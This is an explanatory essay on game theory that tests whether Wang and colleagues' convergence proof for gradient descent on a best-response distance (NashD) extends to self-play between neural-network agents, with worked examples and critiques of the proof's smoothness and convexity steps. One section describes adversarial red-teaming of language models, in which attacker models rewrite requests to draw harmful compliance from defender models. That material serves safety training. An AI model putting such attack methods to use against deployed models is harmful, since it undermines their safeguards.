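# Gradient descent on a best-response distance and self-play between neural-network agents: how far the convergence guarantee reaches

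## Games, best responses and the two training procedures compared

Game theory studies situations in which several decision-makers, called players, each receive a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. Its best-known solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Machine-learning researchers use these terms when they train several AI systems together, because each system's reward then depends on what the others do.

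Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, define a number that measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium, lower it step by step, and present a proof that this procedure converges to an equilibrium when the players' payoff functions are convex. OpenAI uses a different procedure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, the company trained an internal model, GPT-Red, to find security flaws in its GPT models. GPT-Red attacks, defender models block the attacks, and both improve over time. Whether the proof should reassure someone worried about where this kind of training ends up depends on how closely the laboratory's procedure resembles the one in the proof, and on whether the laboratory's game meets the convexity condition.

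### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Matching pennies is small enough to work through by hand. Two players, Even and Odd, each hold a penny, secretly turn it to heads or tails, and reveal it at the same time. Even wins Odd's penny if the two match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. Each cell below lists Even's payoff and then Odd's.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
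| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Heads and tails are the pure strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of them; for example, Even might show heads three times in four. Let p be Even's probability of heads and q be Odd's, and let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, so that x and y run from −1 (always tails) through 0 (a fair coin) to 1 (always heads). Even's average payoff is the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, which is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) = xy. Odd's is −xy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work that translates between game theory and machine learning, uses the same pair of payoffs. The product form depends on the players randomising independently. If both could consult a shared coin, Even's average payoff would generally not equal xy.

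A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. If Odd leans towards heads (y above 0), Even's best response is to show heads every time, which earns y. If Odd leans towards tails, Even should always show tails. If Odd shows heads and tails equally often (y = 0), all of Even's strategies earn zero, so all of them are best responses. Even's best response can therefore jump from one extreme to the other after a tiny change in y. Odd's best response jumps in the same way, except that Odd should show the opposite of whichever side Even favours. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on solving games with learned best responses, treats such jumps as a general problem for games.

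Regret here means what a player would gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays the same. In the literature on repeated play, regret can also mean a loss accumulated over many rounds. Suppose both players show heads three times in four, so x = y = 0.5. Even earns 0.25 on average and could earn 0.5 by always showing heads, so its regret is 0.25. Odd earns −0.25 on average and could earn 0.5 by always showing tails, so its regret is 0.75.

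At a Nash equilibrium, every player's regret is zero. Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, x = y = 0, where both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the losing player would gain 2 by turning the coin over. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a learning algorithm that can only represent deterministic strategies cannot represent the solution of this game, so more training will not help.

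In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, each player's regret is at most ε. At x = y = 0.1 the regrets are 0.09 for Even and 0.11 for Odd, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.11. Researchers usually settle for an approximate equilibrium. As Wang and colleagues note, finding an exact one is PPAD-complete even with two players, which means it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general algorithm.

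Matching pennies is a zero-sum game because the payoffs in every cell add to zero. A general-sum game has no such restriction. For example, two friends are planning an evening, and one prefers the opera while the other prefers football, but both would rather go together than apart. In Garrido-Merchán's version, going to the opera together is worth 2 to the opera lover and 1 to the football fan, going to the football together reverses those numbers, and spending the evening apart is worth 0 to both. The friends' interests partly align and partly conflict, as is usual among colleagues, trading partners and neighbours.

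In general-sum games, an equilibrium need not be a good result for the players. The friends' game has three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. In the third, they miss each other five times in nine and earn an average of 2/3 each, less than either would get from any joint outing. The opera lover could therefore get 2 at one equilibrium and only 2/3 at another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 each and two who defect earn 1 each, but a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting is the best response to anything the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would do better if they cooperated.

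### Following a slope downhill

Gradient descent is a general method for minimizing a function, and most neural-network training uses some version of it. The gradient of a function of one variable is the slope of its curve, and with more variables it is a list of slopes, one for each. The method calculates the gradient at the current point, moves downhill by the gradient times a small fixed number called the learning rate, and repeats. For example, the slope of w² is 2w, so starting at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512, and on towards the minimum at 0. Gradient ascent moves uphill instead, to maximize quantities such as payoffs.

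Where gradient descent ends up depends on the shape of the function. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A single bowl is convex, but two valleys with a hill between them are not, because a line from one valley floor to the other passes below the hilltop.

Suppose one of those valleys has its floor at height 0 and the other at height 3. The floor at height 0 is the global minimum, the lowest point anywhere, while the floor at height 3 is only a local minimum, lower than its surroundings. A descent that starts on the shallower valley's side of the hill settles at height 3, because the slope there carries no information about the deeper valley.

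Descent can also stall at points that are not local minima. A stationary point is one from which no small step lowers the function to first order, that is, roughly in proportion to the step's length. Local minima are stationary, but so are the exact top of a smooth hill and a level shelf partway down, such as the point w = 0 on the curve w³. The sharp bottom of a V is stationary too, because every small step leads up, even though the curve has no single slope there. On a convex function every stationary point is a global minimum, which is why convexity is such a useful assumption in optimisation.

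### One solver, or several learners

The best-response distance of a set of strategies is the sum of all the players' regrets. It cannot fall below zero, because switching to a best response never lowers a player's payoff, and it equals zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. It and its close variants are also called exploitability, NashConv and (after a conversion to zero-sum form) NashD. *ApproxED* explains that such a measure turns the search for an equilibrium into a search for a global minimum. In games with finitely many players and actions, that minimum is known in advance to be zero, because John Nash proved in 1950 that every such game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A descent that gets stuck at 0.4 in one of these games has therefore not reached an equilibrium.

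Distance descent is gradient descent on this number. One program, the solver, has access to every player's payoffs and controls every player's strategy. At each step it calculates how much more each player could earn by switching to a best response, and adds up these amounts. It then works out how the total would change if each strategy shifted slightly, and moves all the strategies together in the direction that lowers the total. Wang and colleagues call this a global view, in contrast to an individual view, in which each player maximises its own payoff regardless of the system as a whole.

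The global view needs a lot of information. The largest random games in Wang and colleagues' experiments had six players with ten actions each, which gives a million combinations of actions, each with a payoff for every player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), on the board game Diplomacy, applied gradient descent to the summed regrets in a much-reduced "meta-game", where a player picks a whole policy instead of a single move. This was tractable while the number of strategies stayed small. The same paper distinguishes its method from the similarly named Exploitability Descent, in which each player independently lowers its own exploitability rather than descending the total.

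Self-play does not need such a table. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself, and many researchers also use the term for separate agents that train side by side. Each agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts to earn more next time, which is reinforcement learning with other learners in the environment. The best-known results come from Go, chess, poker and video games. In a recent example, Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), a simulated robot whose only objective was to score learned soccer against recent versions of itself, so its opponents soon gained each improvement it made.

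The players in self-play need not be rivals. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) trains two models in tandem from random initialisation. A generator writes small programs that output strings of bytes, and a learner is trained to predict those bytes accurately. The generator is rewarded for sequences at the limit of what the learner can predict, so it does badly if the sequences are all too easy or far too hard. Their game is general-sum, like the two friends' choice of evening out.

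Self-play systems differ considerably in design. In Zhang and colleagues' general framework, a training run keeps a population of policies (agents' rules for choosing actions), trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that population, adds it to the pool, and then re-evaluates the pool and revises how it draws opponents. A simpler version, independent gradient ascent, is more useful for comparison with distance descent. Each player follows the gradient of its own payoff and treats the other players as fixed. This version leaves out sampling noise, opponent pools and much else, but it keeps the feature that matters for the comparison, which is that no player's update takes account of another player's regret.

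Matching pennies at x = y = 0.5 shows how much that can matter, because the two procedures move Even's strategy in opposite directions from there. The regrets at that point were 0.25 and 0.75, a total of 1. Lowering either x or y to 0.4 reduces the total to 0.9, so distance descent pushes both players towards the fair coin. Even's payoff xy grows with x while y is positive, so under independent gradient ascent Even shows heads more often and moves away from the fair coin. Odd, whose payoff is −xy, shows heads less often.

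### Attackers and defenders

Adversarial training belongs with self-play in this comparison because an attacker and a defender train against each other, each to raise its own reward. With language models, the attacker writes prompts meant to draw out a bad response, and the defender tries to respond well.

Developers schedule the attacker's and defender's training in different ways. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard routine as sequential, with developers training the attacker, then training the defender on the attacker's prompts, and repeating. *MAGIC* (2026) also takes turns. It freezes the attacker while the defender learns, which pushes the defender towards a best response to that attacker, and then updates the attacker in a step that anticipates how the defender will react. Paulus and colleagues instead update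 two separate models concurrently, so that each adapts to the other's current behaviour. *Chasing Moving Targets* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) has one model alternate between the two roles, so its method, Self-RedTeam, is both self-play in the narrow sense and adversarial training.

Self-RedTeam treats the attacker and defender as opponents in a zero-sum game, but Paulus and colleagues argue that their objectives are not perfectly opposed. Their attacker takes a harmful or benign seed request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender should deflect harmful requests towards safe information and help with benign ones. If the attacker's reward were just the defender's with the sign flipped, the attacker could succeed by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. Paulus and colleagues think this would make the attacker's task too easy and leave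 the defender poorly trained. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. Gibberish then benefits neither side, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

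## The best-response distance and what was proved about it

Wang and colleagues call their version of the best-response distance NashD, and they define it without mentioning regret. For each player, take the highest average payoff that any single action would earn against the others' current strategies. NashD is the sum of these highest payoffs:

NashD(σ) = Σᵢ maxₐ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)

Here σ stands for everyone's strategies, σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and uᵢ for player i's average payoff, while a ranges over player i's actions. Checking single actions is enough because a mixed strategy's payoff is a weighted average of its actions' payoffs, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

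In matching pennies, Even's best reply to Odd's lean y earns |y|, the size of the lean, and Odd's best reply to Even's lean x earns |x|. NashD is therefore |x| + |y|. At x = y = 0.5 it equals 1, the sum of the regrets, 0.25 and 0.75.

### Why zero means equilibrium

NashD equals the best-response distance in every zero-sum game. Each player's term in NashD is its current payoff plus its regret, and the current payoffs in a zero-sum game add up to zero, so only the regrets remain. In these games NashD, like the best-response distance, is therefore never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

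The formula has to be changed for general-sum games. When the two friends choosing between opera and football both go to the opera, neither can do better alone, yet their best available payoffs are 2 and 1, which sum to 3 rather than zero. Wang and colleagues therefore add a dummy player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus everyone else's total. With both friends at the opera, the dummy gets −3, so NashD is zero. If each friend goes alone to their own favourite, both get nothing, both could earn 1 by joining the other, and the dummy also gets nothing, so NashD is 2. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the same method in 1944 to turn any general-sum game into a zero-sum game with one more player.

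The dummy has no choices, so its best available payoff is its actual payoff. It only subtracts the real players' current payoffs from the sum of their best ones, which leaves the sum of the real players' regrets. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, omits the dummy and writes NashD directly as that sum. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, trace the measure to a 1955 paper by Nikaido and Isoda.

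Regrets are never negative, so if NashD is 0.01, no player's regret exceeds 0.01 and the strategies form a 0.01-equilibrium. But NashD measures payoffs, so it can be tiny even when the strategies are far from any equilibrium. If Even and Odd played for a hundredth of a penny and both always showed heads, NashD would be only 0.02, although both strategies would be as far as possible from a fair coin.

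### The algorithm

The solver looks for strategies that make NashD small. It keeps a score for each action, which can be any number, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Changing the probabilities directly could push one of them below 0 or make them add up to something other than 1. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. Scores of 0 and 0 become probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12.

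A run goes as follows:

1. Add the dummy player and give every action a random starting score.
2. Turn each player's scores into probabilities with softmax.
3. Work out what each action would earn on average against the others' current strategies, take the highest figure for each player, and add these up to get NashD.
4. Calculate how NashD would change if each score rose slightly, and move every score downhill by the learning rate times that slope.
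5. Go back to step 2, stop after a fixed number of rounds, and output the last strategies.

Step 3 involves the best responses. With a complete payoff table, finding them takes only arithmetic, though there can be a lot of it. In a game with six players and ten actions each, every player has ten averages to compute, each over the 100,000 combinations of the other five players' actions.

### The theorem

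The convergence result, Theorem 2, makes the strong assumption that every player's payoff function is convex in all the players' strategies taken together. Under this assumption, Wang and colleagues argue that there is a constant L such that gradient descent with a learning rate of at most 1/L "locally minimizes" NashD at a rate of O(L/T), where T is the number of steps. This means the remaining gap is at most a fixed multiple of L/T, so taking ten times as many steps reduces this upper bound to a tenth.

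The first step in the argument is that NashD is convex if the payoffs are, because a maximum or sum of convex functions is also convex.

Smoothness with constant L means that the gradients at two points a distance d apart differ by at most L times d. For w², whose slope is 2w, L is 2. With a learning rate of 1/2, gradient descent on w² reaches the minimum at 0 in one step from any starting point, but a rate of 1 sends it from 1 to −1 and back forever. Keeping the rate at or below 1/L prevents this kind of overshoot. The slope of a smooth function also shrinks near the minimum, so the steps get shorter even though the learning rate stays the same.

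Given convexity and smoothness, the O(L/T) rate follows from a textbook result. Beretta, Cesari and colleagues (2026) cite the same rate for smooth convex functions in *A Minimax Analysis of the Last Iterate of the SubGradient Method* and note that it is the best possible for a fixed step of 1/L.

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues promise convergence to a Nash equilibrium, which sounds like much more than locally minimising a function. In a finite game, a convex NashD has no local minima above zero, so a descent that minimises it approaches equilibrium. Without convexity, only the claim of local minimisation remains, and a local minimum could lie well above zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for that case and rely on experiments instead.

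Wang and colleagues also prove their theorem for a descent that moves the probabilities directly, "for convenience", but their algorithm moves the scores, and softmax can destroy convexity. In matching pennies, let s be Even's score for heads minus its score for tails. Even's contribution to NashD, |x|, is 0 at s = 0, about 0.76 at s = 2 and about 0.96 at s = 4. If it were convex in s, it would be no higher than 0.48 at the midpoint, s = 2. The harm is limited in this game because the fair coin is still the only minimum. But progress is slow for a solver that starts far from the fair coin, because the slope is about 0.035 at s = 4, compared with nearly 0.5 close to the fair coin.

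### A kink at the equilibrium

The smoothness step has a more serious problem, which appears even in matching pennies. *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that the sum of regrets is convex in every two-player zero-sum game and reaches its minimum exactly at the equilibria. But in matching pennies, |x| + |y| has straight sides that meet in a sharp point at x = y = 0, and the slope does not shrink as x and y approach that point.

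Suppose the solver moves x and y directly, with a learning rate of 0.1, and both start at 0.25.

| Step | x | y | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

From then on, x and y jump between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, and the distance stays at 0.1. Starting at the equilibrium might not help either. Both replies are equally good there, and if the solver calculates its slope from just one of them, its next step moves it 0.1 away from the fair coin.

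A smaller learning rate would make the jumps smaller but would not end them, except from a few starting points. No valid L exists for this function. Between x = −0.001 and x = 0.001 the slope changes from −1 to 1, a change of 2 over a distance of 0.002, so L would have to be at least 1,000. As the two points move closer together on opposite sides of zero, the required L grows without limit.

The formula that Wang and colleagues derive for L nevertheless gives a modest value here. It multiplies twice the largest payoff by the number of players and the total number of actions, which gives 2 × 1 × 2 × 4 = 16. This would allow a learning rate of up to 1/16 on the probabilities. Since x is the probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and the two move in opposite directions, such a step shifts x by 0.125. The steps of 0.1 in the table are within this supposed limit, but the descent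 still never settles.

The mistake is in how the proof handles best replies. The gradient of NashD depends on which reply is currently best for each player. To bound how fast the gradient can change, Wang and colleagues compare it at two different sets of strategies, but they use the same best reply, written l*, at both. With the reply fixed, only the other players' strategies differ, and payoffs change smoothly with those. If the best reply switches from heads to tails between the two sets of strategies, however, the gradient jumps, and the comparison doesn't account for the jump.

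Their bound holds within any region where no player's best reply changes, but mixed equilibria usually lie on the borders between such regions. A player randomises at equilibrium only if the actions it mixes earn the same payoff, so several replies tie for best, and the kinks occur at ties. When the equilibrium is mixed, the descent is therefore normally heading for a kink. Ganzfried also notes that NashD is generally not differentiable where replies tie, and describes the update as a subgradient step rather than ordinary gradient descent.

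### What survives

A subgradient is a substitute for the slope at a kink. It is the slope of any straight line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above the graph, so at the bottom of |x| every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. Subgradient descent uses such a number wherever no single slope exists. Steps can increase the function's value, and often do near a kink, but there is a well-developed theory of how close the method gets to the minimum.

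Beretta and colleagues restate the classical bound for a fixed learning rate η. After n points, the best of them exceeds the minimum by at most

½ (G²η + R² / (nη))

where G is the steepest slope of the function and R is the distance from the starting point to the nearest minimum. More steps shrink the part with R but leave the part with G alone. In the matching-pennies example G² is 2 and η is 0.1, so the bound never falls below 0.1, which is precisely where the descent got stuck.

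Getting closer requires smaller steps. If the number of steps n is fixed in advance, the solver can use η = R/(G√n), and the bound becomes GR/√n. In the example GR is 0.5, so the bound reaches 0.01 after 2,500 steps and 0.001 after 250,000. A tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many steps, whereas under Theorem 2 it would take only ten times as many. The solver can also shrink its learning rate as it goes. Zamani and Glineur (2023), in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, found a method whose final point has an error of at most GR/√(N+1) after N steps.

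A more careful proof could not bring back the 1/T rate for this method on kinked convex functions in general. Zamani and Glineur note that their rate exactly matches a known lower bound for any method that learns about such functions only by querying them point by point. Beretta and colleagues prove that, even in a fixed number of dimensions and with a learning rate suited to the length of the run, the worst-case error of the last point shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

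Other methods can do better by using information about the game. At each step, Fasoulakis and colleagues solve a small optimisation problem to find the direction that lowers the sum of regrets fastest, taking into account nearly best replies as well as exactly best ones. At x = 0.05 in matching pennies, Odd's two replies earn almost the same. Taking both into account moves x straight towards 0, where they earn exactly the same, whereas using only the better one leads to overshooting. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that their method reduces the sum of regrets by at least a constant proportion per step, which is much faster than 1/T. Their proof covers only two-player zero-sum games, and they report that their implementation occasionally gets stuck when the required accuracy is much finer than 0.01.

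Another option is to smooth out the kink. In *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) add a bonus for randomising to each player's payoff, so that the best response shifts gradually instead of jumping. The smoothed function does have an L, but L grows as the bonus shrinks, and a large bonus moves the solution away from the original equilibrium. When the bonus is chosen to balance these two sources of error, the guaranteed error of plain gradient descent is again of order 1/√T. For two-player zero-sum games, Fasoulakis and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Hoda and colleagues, who reached an ε-equilibrium in O(1/ε) steps, the rate Theorem 2 was meant to give, using a different algorithm that combines smoothing with a faster descent method.

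The repaired version of Theorem 2 is therefore weaker, but still useful. If NashD is convex, a solver can get as close to zero regret as desired, with an error of order 1/√T after T steps, provided it updates the probabilities directly, replaces any invalid result with the nearest valid strategy, and shrinks its step size suitably.

### The experiments

Wang and colleagues did shrink the steps in their experiments. They ran every method for 1,000 iterations. For their own method, they started with a learning rate of 0.5 and multiplied it by 0.8 every 100 iterations, so it was about 0.067 in the last hundred. In matching pennies, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as in their tests, a step at that final rate moves x by about 0.017 near the fair coin. Steps of that size are too small to matter much in a comparison of approximate solvers, which may be why the flaw in the proof caused no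 visible trouble in practice.

Gradient descent on the best-response distance was compared with three other methods. Each run was scored by the ε of the ε-equilibrium it reached, so lower is better. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the average of the others' past play. In regret matching, players favour actions that would have earned them more in the past. The Tsaknakis–Spirakis algorithm, which handles only two players, also descends on a measure of regret, and it guarantees an ε of at most 0.3393.

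The random games had payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The smallest had two players with three actions each, and the rest had two to six players with ten actions each. Wang and colleagues averaged over 100 games of each size. Their method had the lowest average at every size except the smallest, though the Tsaknakis–Spirakis algorithm scored about the same on two-player games. Regret matching failed on most sizes.

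The results sometimes improved as the games grew, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose everyone in the six-player game picks among their ten actions uniformly at random. Each action's average payoff is then a mean of 100,000 independent random numbers, so all ten means lie within a few thousandths of 0.5, and the largest regret of any player is typically around 0.002. In the two-player game, each mean covers only ten numbers, and the largest regret is around 0.17. So any method that begins with well-spread probabilities starts close to equilibrium in a large random game. Fasoulakis and colleagues saw the same effect in two-player games with hundreds or thousands of actions, and added runs that start from a single pure action because those are rarely so close to equilibrium.

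The other tests used GAMUT, a software library that generates many types of games from the research literature. Wang and colleagues ran 100 games per class. The two-player games had two to five actions, and the others had three to five players with three to five actions each. Their method performed best on nine of the classes with more than two players, including a many-player prisoner's dilemma, majority voting and congestion games, in which players compete for shared resources such as roads. They don't claim that it is best everywhere, and they note that fictitious play does fairly well on most of the games.

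Many of these games are easier than they might seem. Fearnley, Igwe and Savani (2015), in *An empirical study of finding approximate equilibria in bimatrix games*, found that almost all of GAMUT's two-player games have pure-strategy equilibria, and concluded that the library is not an adequate test for approximation methods. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is always the best reply, so the best reply never switches and the descent meets no kink in the distance. Success on such games is little evidence of how well the method handles mixed equilibria.

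Averages can also hide failures. If 99 games end at an ε of 0.001 and one ends at 0.3, the average is only about 0.004. Wang and colleagues report averages, with confidence intervals for the GAMUT games, but not how often a run got stuck or how bad the worst run was. Fearnley and colleagues show that the worst result can be far from the typical one. The Tsaknakis–Spirakis algorithm usually reached 0.01 or better in their tests, but it ended at 0.14 on one game in which players divide soldiers among hills. They then used an evolutionary search to look for bad cases and found a game with five actions per player on which the algorithm ended at 0.3385, almost exactly its theoretical worst case of 0.3393. A random sample of 100 games would be unlikely to include that one. NashD descent has no such worst-case bound in general games, so good averages are weaker evidence for it than for Tsaknakis–Spirakis.

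Ganzfried tested a close relative of the method on a harder kind of game, a simplified three-player poker in which players have private cards and move in turn. Like NashD, the solver descends on the sum of regrets, but it changes the players' plans directly instead of going through softmax. Its results improved steadily over 20,000 iterations with both a five-card and a six-card deck. With five cards, it did about as well as fictitious play on the largest regret and clearly better on the sum. With six, it was beaten throughout the run by both fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation, which extends regret matching to games like poker. Running 1,000 iterations of fictitious play and then descent gave the best results, with both measures well below 0.0001. At least in this game, the method is good at refining a solution that is already decent, but it did not show the broad superiority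 that Wang and colleagues found on random games.

### From the theorem to self-play

None of these experiments involved neural networks or agents that each pursue their own reward. To conclude from Theorem 2 that self-play between neural networks will settle at an equilibrium, one has to accept five further claims:

1. **The distance is convex.** The payoffs in the game that the networks play have to make the sum of regrets a convex function of everyone's strategies.
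2. **Descent on the distance ends at an equilibrium.** With convexity and suitably shrinking steps this holds approximately, at the slower 1/√T rate. Without convexity it needs some other argument.
3. **Self-play follows that descent.** Agents that each raise their own payoff have to move, at least roughly, in the direction that lowers the sum of everyone's regrets.
4. **Neural networks preserve the result.** Training changes a network's weights, and the strategies change only as a consequence, so the guarantee has to survive that indirection.
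5. **Best responses can be computed.** The solver needs each player's best available payoff at every step, and so does anyone who wants to check afterwards how close the trained agents are to equilibrium.

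## What "convex utilities" requires of a game

To prove that the distance is convex, Wang and colleagues assume that each player's utility (payoff) function is convex. Several conditions in game theory have similar names but differ in whose strategies vary. Matching pennies, where Even's average payoff is xy, is enough to tell them apart.

Even's payoff is a straight line when only Even's lean x varies, or only Odd's lean y. A straight line is both convex (a line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph) and concave (it never passes above). But if both leans vary, from x = 1 and y = −1 to x = −1 and y = 1, Even's payoff is −1 at both ends and 0 halfway, so the graph rises above the line joining the ends. The payoff is therefore not jointly convex, meaning convex as a function of both players' strategies together. Theorem 2 assumes joint convexity, so it does not cover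 even matching pennies.

Equilibrium theory traditionally relies on another condition, that each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy. The average of two strategies then earns at least the average of their payoffs. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, called such games concave and proved that they have an equilibrium. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls them convex in its entry *Convex game*, as do Nikaidô and Isoda in the title of *Note on non-cooperative convex game* (1955). Authors who write about costs instead of payoffs also say "convex", because a cost is a payoff with its sign flipped.

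Theorem 2 requires more than concavity in a player's own strategy, though a reader who knows this literature could easily miss this. Every finite game with mixed strategies meets that condition, because a player's average payoff is linear in its own probabilities. If concavity were enough, Theorem 2 would apply to every finite game, which would be startling given how hard equilibria are to compute. The two-action coordination game worked through below is a finite game to which the theorem does not apply.

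The convexity proof uses a third condition, which only requires each player's payoff to be convex in the other players' strategies. Wang and colleagues hold the player's own action fixed, mix two sets of the others' strategies, and compare the payoffs.

### Joint convexity removes the interaction

When three players' payoffs always add to zero, Player 1's payoff is minus the sum of the other two. If all three payoffs are jointly convex, that sum is convex, so Player 1's payoff is concave as well as convex. It must therefore be affine, meaning that its graph has no curvature. The same argument applies to every player and to any number of players.

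An affine payoff is a constant plus a separate term for each player's strategy. Each player controls only its own term, so its best action is the same whatever the others do, although the players can still help or harm one another. Wang and colleagues' dummy player makes every game zero-sum, so if the convexity assumption also covers the dummy, their theorem applies only to games with affine payoffs.

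In finite games, exempting the dummy changes nothing. Suppose player 1 mixes two strategies, p and p′, equally, and player 2 does the same with q and q′. All four combinations are then equally likely, so player 1 earns the average of four payoffs. This mixture lies halfway between (p, q) and (p′, q′), so under joint convexity it earns at most the average of those two. It also lies halfway between (p, q′) and (p′, q), so it earns at most the average of those two as well. The average of all four payoffs can stay within both limits only if the two limits are equal, which gives

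u₁(p′, q) − u₁(p, q) = u₁(p′, q′) − u₁(p, q′)

Switching from p to p′ therefore gains player 1 the same amount whatever player 2 does.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how strict this condition is. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting raises a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator (from 3 to 5) but by only 1 against a defector (from 0 to 1). Defecting is always best, but the payoffs are not jointly convex because the two gains differ. If a lone defector earned 4 instead of 5, both gains would be 1 and the game would meet the condition.

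When players choose quantities from a continuous range and the game is not zero-sum, joint convexity allows more interaction, but it can eliminate the equilibrium. Suppose two players choose x and y between −1 and 1 and earn (x + y)² and (x − y)². The first player does best by choosing the extreme on the same side as y, and the second by choosing the extreme on the opposite side from x, so no pair of choices is an equilibrium. The sum of their regrets is always at least 2.

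### Zero-sum games and the dummy player

In a two-player zero-sum game, the distance can be convex without jointly convex utilities. When Even's action is fixed, Even's average payoff is linear, and therefore convex, in Odd's probabilities. The same holds for Odd's payoff in Even's probabilities, so the players' best available payoffs, |y| and |x|, are convex too. This is why Fasoulakis and colleagues could prove that the distance is convex in every two-player zero-sum game, including matching pennies, which Theorem 2 does not cover.

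The argument can fail with three players, because the probability of two opponents' combined actions is the product of their individual probabilities. Suppose a player earns 1 when its two opponents show different sides of a coin and 0 when they show the same side. The player earns 0 if both opponents always show heads or both always show tails. At the midpoint of these two strategy pairs, each opponent tosses a fair coin, and the player earns 0.5 on average. Convexity would allow at most 0, the average of the payoffs at the two endpoints, so the player's payoff is not convex in the opponents' strategies.

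The difficulty goes away when each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, each against one opponent. *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2022) therefore lists games made up of pairwise zero-sum contests among those its methods can solve with a convergence guarantee.

Adding a dummy third player to a two-person general-sum game makes the payoffs sum to zero, but it does not make the distance convex. The obstacle is the dummy's payoff, which is minus the total that the real players earn. In a finite game that total is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's probabilities but containing products of the two. When the friends choose between opera and football, the dummy gets −3 if both always go to the opera and −3 if both always go to the football. Halfway between, each friend tosses a coin and they meet half the time, so the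 dummy gets −1.5, whereas convexity requires at most −3.

### A test for two-player games

Let R be the table of the row player's payoffs and C the table of the column player's, with p and q their mixed strategies. The distance is

D(p, q) = maxᵢ (Rq)ᵢ + maxⱼ (pᵀC)ⱼ − pᵀ(R + C)q

The first two terms are the players' best available payoffs, and both are convex. The last term subtracts the total that the players currently earn. The distance is convex if and only if every entry of R + C equals a number that depends only on its row plus a number that depends only on its column.

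When R + C splits in this way, the total is linear in p and q, and subtracting a linear function from a convex one leaves a convex function. Such a game has the same regrets as a zero-sum game. Subtracting the column's number from the row player's payoff in each cell, and the row's number from the column player's, leaves payoffs that add to zero. This doesn't change either player's regret, because the amount subtracted from a player's payoff depends only on the other player's choice.

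The converse, also derived here, is that the distance is convex only if R + C splits. Near strategies that give every action some probability, and where small changes do not alter either player's best reply, the first two terms of the distance are linear, so any curvature comes from the total. If R + C does not split, some combined shift in p and q makes the total curve up or down, and reversing one of the two shifts reverses the curvature. The total therefore curves upward in one of these two directions. Because the distance subtracts the total, it curves downward in that direction and is not convex.

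A table meets the condition if, for every choice of two rows and two columns, the four cells of R + C where they cross have equal diagonal sums. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, use this condition to identify "zero-sum equivalent" games, and they prove that two-player games of this type have a convex distance. They offer the prisoner's dilemma as an example of a game equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game, but whether it meets the condition depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs used earlier, the diagonal sums are 6 + 2 = 8 and 5 + 5 = 10, so the game doesn't meet it. If a lone defector gets 4 instead, the sums are 6 + 2 = 8 and 4 + 4 = 8, so it does.

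A game with ten actions per player has to satisfy 81 independent equations of this kind. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of satisfying them all, so the distance was almost certainly non-convex in all of Wang and colleagues' random two-player games. The good results on those games are evidence for the method, but Theorem 2 does not explain those results.

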